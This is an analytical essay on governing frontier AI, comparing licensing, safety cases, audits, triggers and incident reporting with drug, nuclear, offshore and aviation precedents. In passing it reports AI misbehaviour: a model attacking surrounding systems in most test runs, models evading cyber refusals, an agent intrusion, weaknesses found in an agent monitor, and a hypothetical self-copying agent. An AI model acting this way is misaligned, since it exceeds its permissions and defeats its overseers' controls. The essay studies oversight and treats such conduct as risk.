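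Regulators find it very hard to refuse a licence once a developer has spent heavily on a project. In 1956 the expert committee reviewing Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, said it did not have enough information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction anyway, because the owner could answer the open questions before asking to operate. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Two justices dissented, warning that once the owner had spent millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. The committee's doubts were reasonable. The plant got its operating licence, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though the accident harmed nobody outside the plant.

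Economists mostly complain that licensing is too slow and that people die because of the delays. Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About forty new drugs a year reached American patients in the decade before the law, and about sixteen a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for the fall. He also found that few of the drugs on sale before 1962 had been useless, so the law had little waste to remove. He put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

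The law was probably not the only cause. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules, and found that the productivity of drug research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Because the American decline was larger, the law still appears responsible for a good deal of it.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the extra speed saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Haste also does some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before its new deadlines.

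Licensing officials have a reason to be slow. A reviewer who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, while the families of people who died waiting for a good drug seldom know that a reviewer was involved. Accountability after failure therefore makes the licensing agency too cautious, because the harm from a bad approval is easier to see than the harm from a delay.

Peltzman's argument is strong for ordinary medicines but much weaker for products with even a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose ten drugs await review. Nine would each save 500 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 4,000 people before doctors noticed. A one-year review that catches the bad drug would prevent those 4,000 deaths, but 4,500 people would die waiting for the other nine, so patients would be slightly better off without the review. If the tenth product could kill four million people, the review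 would be worth having even if it took ten years.

### Acting before the first disaster

The United States introduced reactor licensing before any accident at a civilian plant, whereas its drug licensing followed a disaster. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened. Legislators had the unusual advantage that no company had a reactor business to defend, because a 1946 law had reserved reactors and their fuel for the government until the 1954 Act let companies in. Hiroshima had also already shown that the technology was dangerous.

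The arrangement had a serious flaw, however, because Congress had told the same commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. The commission had both jobs when it approved Fermi 1, and Congress did not separate them until 1974.

Biologists, by contrast, began by restricting themselves. By the early 1970s they could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacterium found in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

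In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments needed more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the NIH banned a few experiments. An institution that broke the rules could lose its grants.

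The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, after years of work had produced no sign of the feared dangers. Some biologists concluded that they had worried about nothing. But they could not have known this in 1974, and the precaution had delayed some experiments by a few years at most. Conditions also favoured the guidelines, because few laboratories could do the work and most of the American ones depended on one funder. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which hardly mattered in 1976 but would have been a serious gap ten years later.

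In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that fits this case. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and he advised people to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. The biologists' rules were easy to correct because the NIH needed only to issue a revised document.

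Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI presents the same dilemma. Rules written now may be badly designed, but a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He suggests that companies treat safety practices like early versions of a product, by adopting rough commitments and revising them often as they find faults. This is a sensible way to learn from faults that can be found in time, but it leaves each company to judge its own revisions. It also helps less with a danger that has no clear signs before it causes a catastrophe.

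*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that leading scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and that the people who might know work inside companies under secrecy agreements. Hadfield would therefore first require developers to register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they had found. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers could use only registered models, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. This would make Collingridge's dilemma less severe, because officials would learn more early on and still have some leverage later. But a registration duty that begins when a developer wants to deploy a model comes too late for accidents during testing, such as the one at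 Hugging Face.

### Safety cases

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connecting pipelines while Piper Alpha burned, and 167 men died. A government inspector had visited the month before, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be of much use in testing safety.

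In his 1990 report, Cullen wanted each operator to work out how its own platform could kill everyone on board, and to defend its answer. More rules and inspectors alone would not require this, because an inspector can check that an operator has fitted the valve a rule demands without anyone having to analyse the dangers of that particular platform.

Since 1992, British law has required the operator of an offshore platform to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is acceptably safe for its stated use. The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, describes its precautions, and explains how managers will keep them working. It must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that it has taken every precaution unless the cost is grossly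 out of proportion to the benefit. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, question the argument and then accept or reject it, and it is a crime to run a platform without an accepted case.

An accepted safety case works much like a licence. The main difference is who chooses the tests. The FDA largely decides what a drug trial must show, whereas a platform's operator chooses its own methods and must persuade the regulator that they are good enough. A regulator therefore needs less foresight to use safety cases.

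No British platform has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If such disasters happened once every twenty years on average, the chance of going 38 years without one would still be about 15 per cent (e^−1.9).

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and had left some 40 per cent of the hazards open. Most of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they had written the document to confirm it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a similar habit in Japan before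 the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance accompanied "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, one section of which argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The finding means that Anthropic had not shown the model to be safe, not that the model was dangerous. A regulator who reached the same verdict about a British oil platform could keep the operator from starting operations. METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after the model's release, and had no power to withdraw the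 model.

A better safety case may be hard to write for an AI model. An engineer can calculate how a gas fire would spread through a platform, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. A developer might therefore be able to write an honest safety case for a narrow use, such as work on a sealed network, but not for general release. A regulator that took safety cases seriously would then have to refuse general release.

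### Audits, and who picks the auditor

An auditor checks a company's claims against its records and premises, using an agreed standard. For example, the managers of a listed company prepare its accounts, and an auditor samples transactions, confirms bank balances, questions staff and then tells the shareholders whether the accounts give a fair picture. A bad report does not close the company, though lenders may stop lending to it. An audit can stop a dangerous activity only if some other body requires a clean report for the activity to continue.

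Companies sometimes set up such checks themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than twenty entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect German cars and much else. As a warning, the paper also cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron in the early 2000s and overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

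An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how this conflict of interest can distort an audit. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that under the usual arrangement auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, which suggests that the false reports had come from the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill. The factories they visited also cut their pollution.

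Licensing agencies have the same problem when they delegate their work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each plane caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how the system had changed and agreed to leave it out of the manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived these officials.

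Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's software standards, with their thorough documentation and outside validation, as a model for AI. The standards have a good record overall. But Boeing's MCAS software worked as specified, and the specification was unsafe when a sensor failed. Documents showing that a program meets its requirements do not help much if the requirements are wrong.

The FAA delegates some of its safety checks on Boeing aircraft to Boeing employees. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees do the checking, and barred managers from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel found that these employees could still face retaliation.

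The power to stop something also does little good if officials will not use it. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

### Who may restrain whom

A developer can reasonably object that licensing agencies restrain people who have not harmed anyone, whereas the police do not lock people up because others like them might commit a crime. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint of speech, which requires official approval before publication, and AI developers may claim the same protection for their code. In 1999 an appeals court treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing rule for exporting it, but the court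 later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case.

The best reply is that a dangerous activity already affects other people by putting them at risk without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them, though other considerations can outweigh it. A strict version of this right would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore accepts imposing a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and food deliveries by lorry. The same case is harder to make for people who would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe but get little from the product.

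On this view, a developer owes the people it endangers a say before it acts, though not necessarily a veto for each of them. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier gene-splicing work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council asked for a pause of several months and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The panel questioned scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The residents were entitled to a say whether or not the research turned out to be dangerous, and giving them one delayed the scientists only briefly.

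Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid actions that are too risky, even though many of them would have harmed nobody. But he thought they must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. Few licensing systems do this. For example, a drug company whose application fails loses its investment.

People at risk from a dangerous technology have the strongest claim to a say beforehand where liability fails, because the victims of a catastrophic failure would have neither agreed to the risk nor been fully compensated for it. Officials can abuse the power to refuse permission, so restraining developers still requires published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

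Harvard's neighbours had a city council to represent them, but people abroad who are at risk from AI have no equivalent. An American licensing agency would answer to American voters, but most of the people affected by its decisions would have no vote.

### What the law requires of AI developers

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*).

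*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

A year later, on the date given in the EU AI Act's *Article 93*, the European Commission gained powers to enforce them. Under its *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents. Under its *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Most importantly, under its *Article 93*, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is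 higher.

The Commission can therefore stop sales of a model in the EU before it has hurt anyone, and the provider has to justify its safeguards if asked. This is a fairly weak kind of ex ante accountability. A provider can start selling its model without waiting for the Commission's decision, so the Commission has to find problems after customers have begun using it. Even the 1938 drug law gave the FDA sixty days before the first sale. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of a model whose weights the developer has published, and an order to take a model off the European market would do little about one that a company in California uses only in its own laboratories.

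California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to disclose information and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These duties have been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The law does not give anyone the power to stop a model. Its stated aim is "to create more transparency" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

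SB 53 has some force, because a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. But the company writes the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The vetoed SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53.

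Two other Californian proposals concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems whose developers volunteer, and would give those developers some protection from lawsuits in return. AB 1405, from the same year, would set up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. In those versions, neither bill would stop a developer from releasing a model that nobody had certified or audited.

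New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies mainly on disclosure, backed by fines. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, but only from 2028. Judging by Enron and Gujarat, the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

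### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them much the same access as its employees. About two weeks before the White House accord, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. No law set the terms, so evaluators had to negotiate them with the companies they would examine.

Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict of interest when it audited Enron.

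Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

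Even limited redactions can remove important evidence. On 5 November METR published the results of a separate review, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Helping other developers speed up is a real safety concern, but withholding the details also benefits Anthropic.

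OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will spend four months with a team of six examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

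The evaluators can see much less than an employee can. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to staff on an approved list, and none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, as a researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is, however, suing OpenAI.

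Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

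Outsiders can find useful information even with modest access. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and in October METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. Only OpenAI could decide what to do about them. No evaluator at either company can halt a training run or a release, so the response to a bad finding depends on managers and directors.

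Both companies tried to protect those decisions from investors by giving their boards unusual independence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, part of the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law*, argues that this independence is unlikely to last because the stronger pressure comes from employees and technology companies that hold a share of future profits. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. The board took him back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

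## Powers prepared in advance and used on a trigger

Governments can create the authority, reporting channels and staff now, and leave developers mostly alone until a condition fixed in advance, the trigger, occurs. This is a middle option between the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who cannot stop a model, and a licensing agency, which would delay every model, including harmless ones, until it had finished checking. Waiting for better evidence is useful only if someone collects the evidence and can still act on it, and preparing powers in advance provides for both.

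### A rule with five parts

American stock exchanges have had a rule of this kind since 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Under the current version, all share trading normally stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below its previous close. Any such rule has to settle five things:

1. What somebody watches. The exchanges watch a single index, which everyone can see and which changes by the second.
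2. What counts as the trigger. A fall of 7 per cent does, and a fall of 6.9 per cent does not.
3. Who decides. Here nobody does, because the halt is automatic, so a bank that would lose money from it has no one to plead with.
4. What power follows. The exchanges stop trading, but they cannot use the rule to close a bank.
5. How it ends. Trading restarts after fifteen minutes without anyone's permission.

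The US stock market's circuit-breaker rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Its first version set the trigger in points of the Dow Jones index instead of percentages, so as the index rose, smaller percentage falls could halt trading. In 1988 the trigger was 250 points, or about 12 per cent. The exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but by October 1997 a fall of that size was only 4.5 per cent, and it still halted trading. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

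California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have had the same problem because it covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model, and that the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

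AI also has no counterpart to the share index. Developers test for many abilities and can't measure any of them exactly, so somebody usually has to judge whether the trigger has occurred. It then matters a great deal whether the trigger requires an authority to act or only permits it. A requirement is harder to lobby against, but one bad measurement can halt a safe product. If the official has a choice, they can disregard a false alarm, but they may also disregard a real one. For example, the FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash but chose not to.

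### How early the trigger has to be

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but the independent audits it provides for begin only in 2028, eighteen months later. Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. If that length doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) before the audits begin. A model that could do a ten-hour job when the bill became law would have successors that could do a 226-hour job, more than five working weeks, before the first audit. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the factor would be about 6.

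The length of the tasks a model can complete measures its capability, not its danger. A model that can open a dam's floodgates in ten minutes is plainly a threat, while one that can spend five weeks reconciling a company's accounts may not be. The example shows only how much a model could change before an auditor examines it.

The best reason to prepare early is that, by the same arithmetic, preparation and frequent testing let a government leave developers alone for longer. Suppose models become dangerous at a task length of 400 hours. An agency that needs a year to hire staff and obtain its powers must start when models reach 50 hours, three doublings earlier, when most people will see no need for it. An agency that can act within a month could wait until about 336 hours. But if it tests models only every six months, it might miss half a year's growth, so its trigger would have to drop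 to about 119 hours.

### Reports of incidents and near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

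In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to collect confidential reports of such near misses, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns, and alerts the industry and the FAA to hazards. The FAA, unlike NASA, has the power to ground planes. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not protected. The scheme gives up some punishment to obtain information, which is worthwhile when most errors are honest and harm nobody.

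*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found that existing AI incident databases recorded actual harms from released systems but no near misses. The paper proposed that developers report near misses, risk assessments and evidence of dangerous abilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of current and planned training runs. A developer could see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own.

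Confidentiality would be harder to arrange than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have flown a particular approach, but only a few companies have agents that could break into another company's servers, so removing the developer's name from a report would hide little. Protecting individual employees may be more practical. According to Winter and Bullock, California's SB 53 adds protection only for staff who assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law.

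*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares recent rules that set short deadlines for reporting incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as in aviation.

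The EU's two-day limit starts only after the damage has become irreversible, and the other deadlines mostly depend on harm or a clear threat of it. Probably none of them would have covered OpenAI's alert of 27 June, since as far as the staff knew, the agents' message board had hurt nobody. A deadline also requires the company to report without requiring the official who receives the report to act. California's officials could learn of an incident within a day and still have no power under SB 53 to stop the model.

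The EU's code is more useful for preparation because developers must estimate when they might build models that exceed the highest risk tier their current models have reached. An agency with that estimate can at least start hiring before such a model exists.

### Emergency powers

China has begun to plan for AI disasters much as it plans for natural ones. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need broad monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies with four severity levels and ten incident categories.

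The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency law. In the first, prevention and preparedness, companies plan for emergencies. In the second, monitoring and early warning, they watch for them. In the third, response and rescue, a company might cut off access to a model, or a data centre might switch off the computers running it. In the fourth, recovery and reconstruction, everyone involved works out what went wrong.

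Zhang and colleagues think China's measures for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe in advance are underdeveloped, because its existing AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. China already requires companies to register public-facing models and pass an assessment before release. They propose adding tests for dangerous abilities and a written policy on what the company will do when a model passes each threshold. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI could serve as a template. Under it, developers add protections and oversight when a model reaches a yellow line, and reaching a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

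In early 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies without needing a new law. The episode gives some idea of how fast Chinese officials can move, but it is weak evidence about whether they would halt a leading private developer's model, because a state that tells its own offices which software to use is acting rather like an employer.

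Emergency powers could let a government act without waiting for a legislature if, for example, an agent were copying itself from one data centre to another. Winter and Bullock still leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of how governments might use them. Their example is a dispute between the American Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also admit that a government might need the measures at issue, such as forcing changes to a model, in a real emergency.

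### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock instead want radical optionality, building up the government's capacity to regulate while avoiding early restrictions. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form this will take, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that the capacity for oversight takes years to build. A government that accepts these assumptions should make sure it can write and enforce good rules quickly, rather than guess now which ones it will need.

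The proposed measures would mostly give governments information and people. Developers would report to the federal government, and auditors would check those reports. Public bodies would test models themselves and help companies protect model weights from foreign spies. Governments would pay more for technical staff and might keep a reserve corps of private experts to call on in an emergency. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

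The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the "radical" part is how much they should be willing to spend. The essay argues that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is worth its price if it might improve the most important transition in history. That argument is too permissive, since it would justify almost any measure with a small chance of helping. Skilled staff are scarce, and a useless programme would keep them from working on a good one. But the measures on the list are cheap enough to justify by an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

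Comparing the list with the five parts shows a bigger gap. The list covers what to watch and who should watch in detail, but none of its main measures lets an official stop a model. It mentions rules that take effect on a trigger as one promising form of flexible regulation, but proposes no particular trigger. Suppose an excellent testing agency found that a model could disable power grids. It could tell Congress within an hour, but Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and after the elixir deaths it needed about eight months to act even though it had a draft at hand. Radical optionality would make the eventual law better informed, and perhaps quicker, but some power to stop a model has to exist before the agency makes such a finding.

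### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers have written their own triggers. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Holden Karnofsky described the usual form as an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty did not publish the safety framework they had promised.

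OpenAI was the first company to test such a threshold at the top of its scale. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. A group of senior employees recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

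OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then its next major model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened its security rules and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 18 August it added that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

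That run restarted on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released Astra with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what "specified" means. The company can argue that it named the stricter controls on 7 August, so the condition for a halt had already lapsed. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI announced the controls the morning after the alarm, when they were still incomplete, and had not shown that they met any standard. The wording allows both readings, and only OpenAI had the authority to choose between them.

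The threshold changed what OpenAI did. By the company's own estimate, the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the work it monitored, and the delays were costly. OpenAI also had some evidence for its judgment. In one of its tests, models had tempting chances to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took them in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another of the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for Sol. An outside body might have agreed that this evidence was enough, or might have asked about the 8.5 per cent of attempts that Astra did not refuse.

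One of the August changes introduced a better trigger than the Critical threshold. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, which was not the case when the alert came on 27 June. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later extended the idea by requiring a safety review, still run by the company itself, before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

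### The dropped pause pledge

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of its models if its safety measures were inadequate. It removed the promise in February 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden while the others continue.

Suppose five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If one pauses, the total chance falls from about 4.9 to 3.9 per cent, so the public gets a fifth of the protection it would get if all five paused, and the careful company loses its customers. If the customers and engineers move to a more reckless rival, the total may not fall at all. This is a reasonable argument for wanting everyone to stop together, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had rivals.

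METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks. Without clear thresholds, he feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises in small steps and no single step makes anyone stop. His worry, which seems right, is more about the loss of the trigger than about the company's intentions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, says that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic can evidently still slow down when it wants to, but without the promise nobody could point to a condition and ask why the company had not stopped.

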